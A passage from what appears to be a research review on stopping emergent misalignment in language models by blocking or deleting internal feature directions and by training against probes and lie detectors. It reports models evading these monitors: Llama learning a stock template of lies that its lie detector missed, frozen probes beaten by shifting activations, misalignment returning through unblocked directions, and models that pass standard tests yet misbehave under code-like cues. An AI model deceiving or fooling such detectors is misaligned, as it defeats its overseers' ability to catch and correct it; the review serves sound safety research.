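On the burden of proof, Nanda replied that if a method taught models to hide, outsiders could easily demonstrate it, and that he would probably assign the work to a junior researcher himself. But he said critics would also have to show either that the method had failed at its job or that the tool it broke was useful and important. This standard is hard to meet while interpretability is immature, because critics can't yet point to an audit that companies rely on. Outsiders also can't easily test a method that a company keeps secret, as Goodfire does with some of its work.

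How urgent this is depends partly on how soon companies could use these methods. Nanda expected the engineering to deter them unless the gains were large, because frontier training systems are highly optimised and mistakes are expensive. A commenter replied that the changes would take at most a few days and that regular refitting wouldn't be much harder. Nanda conceded that using a probe's score as a reward would be easier than the other methods, but he still thought companies would want a significant benefit before trying it.

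## Can blocked behaviour return through directions left uncovered?

Nanda expected even an imperfect block on an internal direction to prevent emergent misalignment. Researchers have tried several such blocks, and the most closely studied one worked well at first but failed as training continued.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes the standard example, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

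Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to compare activations before and after such fine-tuning. They found several "misaligned persona" features, of which one for a toxic persona controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later found that other features weaken at the same time, and that strengthening some of them realigns the model. A block may therefore have to cover both the strengthening of some features and the weakening of others.

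*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that superficial properties of the training data, such as reply length, can strongly affect how lasting the change appears.

### How BLOCK-EM chose its 20 features

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. After one epoch (one pass through the examples), 40% of the model's answers to 29 unrelated prompts were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

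To find the features responsible, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 dictionary entries, trained on layer 20 of the model's 32 layers. They ran the original and misaligned models on 44 other prompts and picked out the 250 features whose activations had risen most and the 250 whose activations had fallen most. Many of these could have changed without affecting behaviour, so the researchers tested them by steering, pushing the original model along each feature to see if it became misaligned and the misaligned model the opposite way to see if it recovered. This left a shortlist of at most 80. For each, they looked for the strongest steering that kept incoherent replies to 10% or less, and they chose the 20 features with the largest effects within that limit.

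They then started again from the original model and fine-tuned it with a penalty on those 20 features. At each step, a frozen copy of the original model reads the same text, and the penalty compares each feature's activation in the two models. For a feature that rises in misaligned models, the penalty is

max(0, new activation − original activation)²

and for a feature that falls, the two activations swap places. Suppose a rising feature has an activation of 0.5 in the original model. If training raises it to 0.8, the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09. If training lowers it to 0.2, there is no penalty. The researchers multiply the total by a strength, λ, and add it to the ordinary training loss. Every other feature is free to change.

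The ordinary loss still rewards bad financial advice. Ustaomeroglu and Qu wanted the model to learn it without the misbehaviour spreading to other subjects, which makes this a demanding test.

### Success over one epoch

At λ = 1,000, misalignment fell from 40% to 21% with almost no loss of coherence. At λ = 100,000 it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of replies were incoherent. Part of that incoherence seems to come from the later layers adjusting to the constraint. When the researchers froze layers 21 to 32, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed near its usual level.

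Blocking the features also reduced misalignment when training on data not used to choose them. Ustaomeroglu and Qu reused the 20 features from financial advice while fine-tuning on bad data from six domains. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average. Incoherent replies rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by 4.14% relative to training without the block.

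A penalty on 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, so the benefit did not come from constraining the model in general. Penalising the 20 features that had changed most, chosen without the steering tests, gave only part of the reduction. Blocking only the rising features or only the falling ones reduced misalignment less than blocking both, which fits OpenAI's finding that both kinds of change matter.

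The researchers also varied coverage, the share of the routes to a behaviour that a penalty acts on, by blocking between 1 and 20 features. Misalignment dropped sharply when about 13 were blocked. The three features added between 10 and 13 did little when blocked alone, so the drop probably came from the number blocked. With only 10 features blocked, the model seems to have had enough other directions to produce most of the misbehaviour.

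### The return of misalignment

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs with the penalty still in place, misalignment gradually came back, even at high penalty strengths. One model trained for two epochs at λ = 3,000 gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time, compared with 40% for a model trained for one epoch without the penalty. The penalty stayed near zero throughout.

The penalty covers only the replies in the financial training data, so a value near zero doesn't directly show that the 20 features stayed inactive on the test prompts, where the misalignment appeared. Misbehaviour that continues despite a low penalty therefore looks like evasion, but isn't direct evidence of it.

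The researchers considered three explanations, which could all be partly true. One is that the features had drifted. The dictionary was fixed before training, so if the model's representations moved, an entry that once tracked misalignment might no longer do so. They measured how well the dictionary still reconstructed layer 20 and found that its accuracy had held up. They describe this as a light check, and it is weak evidence against drift. Korznikov's experiments showed that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without containing the right features, so it could also still reconstruct them well after a few important entries had changed their meaning.

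Another possibility is that layers 21 to 32 learn to produce misaligned answers from activations that look harmless at layer 20, where the penalty acts. To test this, the researchers froze those later layers and repeated the long training runs. Misalignment still returned, so changes in those layers are not necessary for it.

They also used activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another while it runs. In the model that had become misaligned again, they replaced the layer 20 activation with the original model's for each generated token. Misalignment fell to zero, with no incoherent replies and only 2% refusals. The later layers kept their new weights but did not produce misaligned answers from the original model's activations. In a separate test that patched only the prompt tokens, patching earlier layers reduced misalignment more than patching later ones. Together,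 these results place the source of the returning misalignment at or before layer 20, but they can't identify the directions involved because patching replaces the whole activation.

The remaining explanation is that the 20 blocked features did not cover every direction at layer 20 that can carry the misalignment. The researchers repeated their search, comparing the model that had become misaligned again with the original, and found another 20 features at layer 20 that could induce or repair misalignment. These features were individually weaker, averaging 14% on a score that adds the two effects, against 24% for the first set.

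Finally, the researchers trained with a larger blocked set that included features from this second search. Misalignment was lower at every epoch and strength they compared. This is expected if the original set was incomplete, but the larger set also had 100 features, compared with 20 in the original. In their one-epoch experiments, larger sets suppressed more misalignment regardless of where the features came from, and the source made little difference between sets of the same size. A fairer comparison would have used 100 features chosen without looking at the model that had become misaligned again. Blocking more features helped, but the experiment can't show that the newly found features caused the improvement.

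Incomplete coverage is still the best-supported of the three explanations. To establish displacement, researchers would also need to measure the original features on the test prompts and find evidence that the new features belong to a different process. The new features could instead be part of the old process, with its signal shifted to other dictionary entries.

### Deleting a direction during training

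A penalty makes a direction costly to use, but a model can still use it if the gain is large enough. Concept ablation fine-tuning deletes the direction instead. Each time the model processes text during training, the developer replaces the activation h at chosen layers with

h − (h · v)v

where v is the unwanted direction, scaled to length 1. If v = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then h · v = 2 and the new activation is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along v. After training, the developer switches the deletion off and tests the model.

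Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, deleted a single persona direction while training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. Broad misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, while deleting a random direction left it at 4.4%. The model still learned to write insecure code, which made up 8.0% of its coherent code, compared with 10.4% in the random-direction run. Each figure comes from one training run, and the starting rate of misalignment was low.

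Drake and Eberstadt's measurements also suggest why it worked. In the starting model, moving activations towards the persona lowered the training loss more on insecure code than on secure code, while moving them in a random direction had almost no effect. They conclude that the persona is a shortcut for a model with too few trainable weights to learn the narrow skill separately. When they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, moving activations towards the persona no longer affected the loss, and only 0.3% of answers were misaligned.

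The same paper reports a case where steering away from the persona increased misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the 7-billion-parameter version on bad medical advice, about 24% of its answers were misaligned. When they also steered it away from the persona throughout training, about 50% were misaligned, and misalignment rose in all three training runs. Steering along random directions did not increase misalignment.

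Steering subtracts a fixed amount, whereas deletion removes the whole reading, whatever its size. Suppose the data favour a persona reading of 5 and steering subtracts 4. The model can reach 5 only by learning to produce 9 before the subtraction, so when the steering stops, the reading is 9. Tang and colleagues tested the reverse, called preventative steering. When steering subtracts, training can strengthen the misbehaviour along the original direction, so it doesn't need a new one.

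Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, deleted several directions at once, with more complete success. Nadaf extracted them from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning, by comparing the model's activations on identical replies under prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or careful. Deleting these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%.

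Nadaf also reports that misalignment did not return in a second epoch, unlike in BLOCK-EM. But his model never learned the bad advice it was trained on. Its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero, whereas the blocked models in BLOCK-EM kept most of theirs. Nadaf acknowledges that the deletion may have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character. If so, his experiment shows that wide coverage can prevent the misbehaviour, but not that it can do so without impairing what else the model learns.

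Deletion was much less effective when Nadaf applied it to the same directions only after training, as the model generated its answers. Misalignment then fell by just 36%. The remaining misalignment may have come through other directions, or deletion at that stage may be a weaker intervention. He also edited the trained weights to try to remove the directions. Injecting a small amount of the persona brought misalignment back at the same dose as in the unedited model, and about 97% of the persona signal lay inside the space the edit was meant to clear. The edit had failed to remove the original route, so misalignment could return without using another.

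It is also unclear how far one set of directions covers other kinds of bad data. In BLOCK-EM, features found with financial advice worked across six domains. Drake and Eberstadt found only weak overlap between the persona directions produced by insecure code and by bad medical, financial and sports advice. Deleting the code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice did not reduce its misalignment, although deleting the model's own direction cut it from 21% to 10%. The results may differ because BLOCK-EM's twenty features cover more than a single direction does, but the two studies also used different models and methods.

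### Redundant encoding after erasure

Researchers working on concept erasure encountered a version of this problem before anyone described emergent misalignment. Concept erasure tries to remove a piece of information, such as a person's gender, from a network's activations. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a formula that removes everything a linear probe could use while changing the activations as little as possible. The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear probes. The earlier example, with lies split between (2, 1) and (−2, −1) and honest replies at (0, 0), already meets LEACE's standard, but a probe that measured distance from (0, 0) would detect every lie. *LEACE* also notes that, in the worst case, information could remain in an encrypted form that no practical probe could read.

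*MANCE* (2026) surveys methods that go further by training nonlinear probes and removing the information those probes find. These methods can still damage other information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that a concept became steadily harder to recover as the paper's method kept fewer dimensions of the activations.

Even perfect linear erasure at one layer may not last to the next layer. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of spatial extent from a network trained on astronomical data. After the next attention step, which combines information from different tokens, a linear probe could read the measure nearly as well as before. The network had not been trained against a probe, and its weights were fixed. It could rebuild the measure from information the erasure had left behind.

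The astronomy network could already restore the information, whereas the blocked language model in BLOCK-EM became misaligned again only after more training. A developer who blocks a direction at one layer therefore has to consider both the alternatives a model already has and the ones it could learn.

Blocking more directions is the obvious remedy, but it becomes expensive when wanted and unwanted features overlap. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) calculates a minimum cost. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between two feature directions, so that 0 means they are at right angles and 1 means they are identical. A linear edit that removes one feature and fully preserves the other must stretch some activations by a factor of at least

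1 / √(1 − ρ²)

At ρ = 0.6 the factor is 1.25, and at 0.99 it is about 7. Deleting the unwanted direction avoids the stretching but also removes part of the wanted feature. At ρ = 0.9, only 19% of the wanted feature's squared length remains. This bound applies to linear edits, not penalties, but BLOCK-EM reports a similar trade-off. Large enough blocked sets tended to reduce performance on the trained task, and combining a large set with a strong penalty could destabilise training.

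### What changes when the data stop rewarding it

The training data in BLOCK-EM rewarded bad financial advice in every epoch but did not directly reward misbehaviour on other subjects, so continued reward may not explain why misalignment returned. After one epoch, at moderate penalty strengths, the blocked model already gave bad financial advice about as well as an unblocked one. On Nanda's account, training should by then have done little to push it towards broad misbehaviour. Misalignment returned anyway, which counts against that prediction, at least for this model and method.

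Drake and Eberstadt's shortcut offers a possible explanation. If a misaligned persona makes the bad advice slightly easier to predict, training can keep favouring it after the model has mostly learned the task. They found that the shortcut mattered most when LoRA had few trainable weights, and BLOCK-EM also used a fairly small LoRA. But in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments with insecure code, the effect appeared in models with 32 billion parameters but not 7 or 14 billion, so the explanation may not apply to an 8-billion-parameter model trained on financial advice.

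A direct test would be to make two copies of a blocked model after one epoch and keep the penalty on both, then train one on more bad advice and the other on correct advice. If only the first became misaligned, continued pressure from the bad advice would be the likely cause. BLOCK-EM does not include this comparison, so the role of that pressure remains an inference.

Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its alignment, so the behaviour can fade quickly with further training on different data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance. Blocking the behaviour for one epoch could therefore be enough if the task needs only one epoch of training.

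A blocked trait may return even after training stops rewarding it. In small artificial networks, *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that training on unrelated data could restore an erased concept. The erasure often left the weights close to their old values, and because concepts shared features, restoring one concept's features could bring back another concept. A developer who blocks a trait and then trains the model on harmless data would need to test for the trait again.

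Blocking is more likely to fail when training keeps rewarding the behaviour directly. A model that gets away with reward hacking earns a higher score each time, until training ends or the grading is fixed. BLOCK-EM's later epochs are probably a better guide to this case than its first. Inoculation prompting, which changes what the examples teach, and fixing the grading would both reduce the pressure towards the behaviour, so less would depend on blocking every route to it.

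## Does updating the detector prevent evasion, and can the trait still be read afterwards?

BLOCK-EM penalised the same 20 features throughout training, and misalignment returned while the penalty stayed near zero. A developer could instead keep refitting the detector so that it tracks the trait as the model changes. Nanda expected refitting to work better than a frozen probe, but eventually to produce a model that no such probe could read. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* provides evidence on both points.

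### Frozen and updated probes compared

The researchers needed models that would help with harmful requests, so that any improvement would come from the probes. They used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which was never trained to refuse, and a copy of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal behaviour removed. They fitted the first probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless replies from a public dataset.

Training lasted up to 50 steps. At each step, the model answered eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the researchers penalised the probe's readings of those answers. The KL penalty limited changes in the model's behaviour on other, harmless exchanges. The researchers calculated gradients through the probe and did not grade the text.

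The researchers froze the probe in some runs and refitted it after every step in others, either continuing from its current weights or starting from scratch. For each refit, they ran the same 1,500 labelled replies through the changed model to get new activations. They also tried replacing the single linear probe with sets of 16 probes that had curved boundaries.

The table shows StrongREJECT scores on 40 harmful requests not used in training, and the AUROC of a new linear probe fitted afterwards.

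| Probes used in training | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | New probe, Mistral | New probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| One linear, frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| One linear, updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| One linear, refitted from scratch | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Sixteen curved, frozen | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Sixteen curved, updated | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
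| Sixteen curved, refitted from scratch | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Sixteen frozen probes worked no better than one, although they constrained the activations more tightly. Wider coverage had helped in BLOCK-EM, but here updating the detector as the model changed mattered far more. Varying the number of updated curved probes on Mistral from 1 to 64 barely changed the results.

The frozen linear probe failed because training moved the activations for harmful and harmless replies in the same direction, until both lay on the side of the boundary that the probe treats as harmless. The two groups stayed distinct. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where w = (2, 1) and b = −3, suppose harmful replies are at (2, 1) and harmless ones at (0, 0), so the probe's readings are 2 and −3. If training moves every activation by (−1.2, −0.6), the readings become −1 and −6. The penalty is now zero,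 but the gap between the two readings is still 5.

Refitting the probe resets b to 0, so the readings return to 2 and −3 and the harmful replies again incur a penalty of 3. A uniform shift therefore benefits the model for at most one step, and training has to lower the readings some other way. In these experiments, the changes that did so mostly also made the answers less harmful.

This is evasion without any sign of displacement, because moving the signal across a fixed boundary was enough.

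The updated probes changed direction as well as threshold, turning by up to about 90° during training. The representation of harmfulness may not have moved as far, because probes for the same trait can point in very different directions even when the model stays the same. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes to different samples of replies from one unchanged model. The average cosine between the probes' weights was 0.25, an angle of about 76°.

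### What the models wrote instead

The probe penalty specifies what to avoid, but not what a good answer looks like. At the checkpoints in the table, the models trained with continuously updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. They often changed the subject to something harmless. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, Llama gave a recipe for a "bomb dish". Other replies, such as a program with no working parts, looked like compliance but contained nothing usable.

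Many replies were broken, especially Mistral's. A request for a way to post fake reviews produced a list of bare numbers that ran past 60. StrongREJECT scores such text as harmless, so part of the improvement came from damaging the model's ability to answer harmful prompts at all. The damage was mostly confined to those prompts. The researchers chose checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original model's average score on general tests, though Llama's score for following instructions fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

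Training against dishonesty had a better outcome. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, which establishes what a model believes and then counts how often it contradicts that belief under pressure. Honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one updated linear probe, 0.70 with 16 curved probes and 0.75 with a set of linear ones, and the replies stayed coherent. Asked for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers and a secret congressional hearing, while a trained model objected that the animal was real.

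The probes had learned from lies told on instruction, a different kind from those in MASK, so the gain on MASK extends beyond the training examples. But the comparison with frozen probes covered only harmfulness, so the honesty results don't show how much updating the probes contributed.

Even the reduction in harmfulness was fragile. The researchers fine-tuned their Llama models on 400 ordinary conversations with no harmful content. The harmfulness of the model trained with 16 updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83, and the other three models they tested also became harmful again. The harmfulness of the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its conventional safety training intact, rose only from 0.11 to 0.12.

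Until then, the updated probes had achieved removal, since the model had mostly stopped giving harmful answers to new requests. The relapse shows that the model had kept the ability to give them and needed no further reward to start again. One untested explanation is that the probe training had made a small change to a model already disposed to comply, and further training overrode it. Results on ordinary requests are also weak evidence of security, because attackers can design methods specifically to defeat internal monitors.

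### What a readable trait shows

The right-hand columns of the table test Nanda's prediction. He was right that updating would make the training more effective and that a new probe would work after training against a frozen one. But new probes worked almost as well after training against updated probes. For harmfulness, the new probes' AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90 at the checkpoints trained against continuously updated probes, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99.

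These figures come from the best-performing layer, so they could hide damage at other layers. When the researchers fitted a new probe at every layer, the trait was harder to read at some later layers, but only in the runs where they had refitted probes from scratch. This is the study's closest result to the damage Nanda feared.

His prediction also concerned repeated refitting under continued pressure, but this training run was short, at 50 steps of 16 replies. The result shows that a developer can sometimes change behaviour a lot before the trait becomes much harder to read. It doesn't show what would happen after thousands of steps, or when the misbehaviour earns a reward that training has to overcome.

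The trait may also have stayed readable because the penalty applied only to replies the model wrote itself. Once those replies registered as harmless, the penalty disappeared, and nothing pushed the model to change how it represented harmful text from another source. The researchers measured readability on that kind of text, using labelled replies from the public dataset. This explanation is an inference, but a developer could test it by adding a penalty on the supplied text and checking whether new probes then failed.

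A high AUROC on supplied text means the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless content, which it may need to do to avoid writing harmful content. When a new probe scored one of Llama's harmless recipes word by word, it gave its highest scores to "bomb", so the concept was present even though the model hadn't given any dangerous instructions.

For the same reason, a developer can't judge whether training worked by whether the trait is still readable. New probes scored 0.90 on Llama whether it was trained with a frozen linear probe or an updated one, but the model's harmfulness score was 0.53 with the frozen probe and 0.22 with the updated one. The developer can use a new probe, but still has to run it on the model's own answers and check the results against what those answers contain.

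The new probes were also not a fully held-out test, because they were of the same general kind as some of those used in training and learned from the same labelled examples. The researchers partly addressed this by trying other datasets. On harmful requests from a source used in neither training nor evaluation, new probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99, close to their results on the original models.

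### Choosing between replies

In their toxicity study, Wehner and Fritz compared penalising a probe's reading with using that reading to choose training examples. They asked a version of Gemma-3-1B without alignment training to respond to toxic online comments. For each of 10,000 comments, the original model wrote five replies, and a probe picked out the least and most toxic. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model to favour the least toxic reply over the most toxic one. For comparison, they repeated the process with a classifier that read only the text.

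All the methods reduced toxicity, from 23% of replies in the original model to 11% with the text classifier, 14% with one probe and 15% with ten. These rates come from 100 test comments, so the methods differ by only a few replies.

The training methods differed more in how well new probes could read the trait afterwards. The new probes' AUROC was 0.770 after training on the text classifier's choices, 0.926 after training with one probe and 0.992 after training with ten. Probes that the researchers had fitted before training and held out showed the same order, at 0.866, 0.938 and 0.994.

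Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing replies by their probe scores encourages the model to keep the features the probe reads. Another, simpler reason the probes did little damage is that they only scored replies from the original model, so the model in training gained nothing by changing its own activations. This doesn't explain why the text classifier did more damage. If that result holds up, training on outputs alone, which Mowshowitz's rule permits, can also make a model harder to read. But each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers describe their results as noisy.

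Wehner and Fritz had less success when they penalised the probe's reading directly. Supervised fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the toxicity rate from 22% to 38%, and adding a frozen-probe penalty only limited the rise to 35%. The probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 for training probes when there was no penalty, which suggests a little evasion. They think the readings fell for both toxic and non-toxic replies while their ranking mostly stayed the same, much as in the harmfulness experiments. New probes still had AUROCs between 0.957 and 0.973.

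They also acknowledge that high readability in the preference results doesn't show whether a model has stopped processing toxic content in the old way or still does so and merely writes inoffensive replies.

### When a lie detector produces better liars

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) deliberately rewarded undetected lies more than the truth. They built a dataset of about 65,000 situations, each with a truthful reply and a deceptive one, and trained a lie detector on 5% of it. They used the detector to label the rest, scoring an undetected lie 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. This represents a company whose ordinary reviewers prefer a pleasing lie unless the detector flags it.

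If the detector catches a fraction t of lies, a lie picked at random earns on average

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

which is less than the truth earns whenever t is above one third. A model that couldn't tell which lies would get through should therefore become honest even with a mediocre detector. Yet after reinforcement learning with a detector that caught 57% of lies, Llama-3.1-8B lied in 93 of 100 test replies. On the formula, random lies would have earned only 0.29 points. The model had learned to produce the kind of lie that the detector missed.

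Of the three conditions that affected the result, the detector's accuracy mattered most. When the detector caught less than about 70% of lies, reinforcement learning produced models that lied most of the time, but when it caught 95%, the model lied in 8% of replies.

The training method mattered too. Reinforcement learning on the model's own replies gave the model many chances to find lies that earned a reward. DPO used fixed pairs of replies, and its models lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. The original Llama model already lied in about 22% of cases, so DPO mostly avoided making the model worse.

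The result also depended on the KL penalty, which pushes the model to write like the original model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one left the model giving undetected lies about 90% of the time. At the weakest setting, training produced a template that reliably fooled the detector. Every reply followed it, opening with a note of caution and a vague reference to "initial reports".

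Cundy and Gleave's detector, like the one in Goodfire's work on hallucinations, read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, not those of the model in training. Goodfire reported no evasion, but Cundy and Gleave's results show that this safeguard isn't sufficient, because a model can learn wording that the detector misclassifies from the frozen copy's activations. This is evasion, but it isn't evidence that the misbehaviour moved into unmonitored internal representations.

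Much of the evasion was also shallow. Many undetected lies still scored well above honest replies and just below the detector's threshold. A lower threshold would have caught them but also flagged more honest replies.

The success of accurate detectors may depend on undetected lies being too rare to learn from. In reinforcement learning, the score came from a separate reward model, which had to learn from labelled pairs which lies to score highly. When Cundy and Gleave gave this reward model more informative labels, the detector had to catch more than about 75% of lies before training produced honesty, up from about 60% in the comparable runs. They expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, which would raise the required detection rate further, although detectors also become somewhat more accurate as models grow. Their experiments with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed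 no clear trend.

They recommend using detectors that catch over 90% of lies, keeping the model close to an honest original, limiting exploration, and reserving other monitors to check the result. Limiting exploration would be hard in reinforcement learning on a task where the model must discover new strategies.

### When a probe goes out of date by itself

A probe can become less reliable even when nobody trains the model against it. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted probes for harmful requests, private information and two other properties in models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then kept the probes fixed while the models went through routine updates. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of comparisons. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of comparisons.

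In most of these cases, the information was still present but had moved. Across 42 comparisons, new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Probes for private information were the most fragile, and probes that distinguished unsafe requests from similar safe ones were the least fragile. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect when Qwen2.5-3B was lightly trained to refuse harmful requests. Standard probes lost roughly 8 to 10 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale.

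Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training. A simple map between the old and new activations, fitted without labels, restored their performance in all nine cases. But when a different training objective pulled activations towards an approximate reconstruction of themselves, new probes failed too, which suggests that the information was gone.

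A detector may stop working as intended even when its AUROC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept the threshold fixed while they replaced the model with a later version. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. The readings had shifted relative to the threshold while their order stayed almost the same.

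That is close to what happened when researchers penalised a frozen harmfulness probe, although here there was no penalty. Most of the large changes made the probes flag too much, but in one comparison the false alarm rate fell by at least half. A developer who saw only the falling rate could mistake drift for evasion. In nine comparisons where Shire and Kim reset the threshold using stored harmless prompts, the false alarm rate returned to its target.

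Repeating the same training without the probe penalty would help to separate the penalty's effect from ordinary drift. Wehner and Fritz's fine-tuning experiment included such a run, and their training probe's AUROC fell further with the penalty than without it. This is some evidence that the penalty caused the extra fall, though again from one run. The harmfulness experiments have more direct evidence, because the researchers counted harmful answers and found that they continued after the frozen probe had stopped flagging them. That fall in the probe's reading was evasion in the sense used here, however much ordinary drift may have contributed to it.

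### Would a new probe reveal behaviour that nobody has labelled?

A new probe learns whatever distinction its labels describe. If the misbehaviour is missing from the labelled examples, the probe may fail to detect it even when the model represents it clearly.

Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* demonstrates this with a small game that gave Gemma-2-9B a secret value, 0 or 1, and rewarded it for telling an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. A probe fitted only to conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. A new probe fitted to labelled conversations with both the ally and the rival scored 1.000 on the same activations.

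The problem was the labels. The true value and the answer the model was supposed to give were always the same with the ally and opposite with the rival, so the ally examples couldn't show which of the two the probe had learned to read. Reversing the faulty probe would have given an AUROC of 0.994, but a developer would need labelled lies to know to reverse it. The successful probe also had about twice as many examples. The game is artificial, and because its prompts state the secret value outright, the successful probe may only have been reading a stored copy.

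Refitting a probe can also falsely suggest that a model is hiding information. Jayabahu changed only the instructions given to Llama-3.1-8B, not its weights, and fitted a new probe to honest conversations under each set of instructions. Under one set, the new probe scored 0.080 on lies, while an older, unchanged probe scored 0.986. Both probes had scored perfectly on honest conversations. A developer who ran only the new probe might have concluded that the model had started to conceal the truth.

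Probes fitted to one kind of misbehaviour can sometimes detect another. In the honesty experiments on Qwen3-14B, new probes fitted to lies told on instruction scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on lies from a separate deception game. On MASK, where the model lies under pressure, the same approach scored only 0.69 to 0.72. It had scored 0.73 before training, so the training did little to cause this weakness. A developer without labelled examples from MASK could not have discovered the weakness from the probe.

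As a remedy, Dingeto proposes training the model to keep chosen information readable, by adding small predictors that must recover it from the activations. In a model with 160 million parameters, this raised the AUROC of new probes for a chosen set of words from about 0.8 to at least 0.97, with little loss in the model's ability to predict text. Someone still has to choose the information in advance. An early version with 512 words failed because its predictors could score well by always predicting that a word was absent, and only a separate probe revealed the problem.

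Finding an unlabelled behaviour therefore requires some other evidence that it exists. In BLOCK-EM, the researchers could search for the features behind the returning misalignment because they had seen the model's misaligned answers. If the model had misbehaved only in situations they never tested, they would not have known to compare it with the original.

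## Does passing the listed tests show that the behaviour is gone?

*Conditional misalignment* describes models that gave few or no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but gave more when the researchers reworded the questions to resemble the training data. The researchers had trained all the models on the kind of data that causes emergent misalignment, and had used one of three common remedies: mixing in harmless examples, training on harmless examples afterwards, or telling the model during training that it may misbehave (inoculation prompting).

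The standard test has eight open-ended questions unrelated to the training data, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" The researchers collected 100 answers per question from each model and had GPT-4o judge them.

### Mixing in harmless examples

Wang and colleagues had already found that harmless data reduce emergent misalignment. This makes sense because becoming malicious in general may help a model predict bad examples, but it makes harmless ones harder to predict. With enough harmless examples in the mix, general malice should no longer improve the model's predictions overall.

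The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. On the standard questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture.

The researchers then asked the same questions with an added instruction to format the answer as a Python string. These prompts resembled the coding examples but didn't ask for a program. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were now misaligned. With 90%, 25.0% and 43.3% were. For GPT-4o, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered misalignment by only 2.7 percentage points. Models trained on only 5% insecure code still gave some misaligned answers.

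A second experiment made the harmless and harmful examples much more alike. The researchers wrote recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. GPT-4o, trained on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the question about a quick buck mentioned the maritime industry, 4.3% of answers were misaligned, and the rate was 8.7% for a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. These rates are much lower than for code, but the cue was also weaker, since the questions had nothing to do with cooking. The trained model did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so that test did not reveal the misalignment either.

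The mix of training data helps explain these results. Suppose 20 of every 100 examples are insecure code and 80 are harmless chat. A model that becomes malicious everywhere fits the 20 but does badly on the 80. A model that writes insecure code and is otherwise unchanged fits all 100, but so does a model that turns malicious whenever a prompt looks like code. The data doesn't favour either of these last two, because no example puts an ordinary question in a code-like format. The Python instruction creates that combination.

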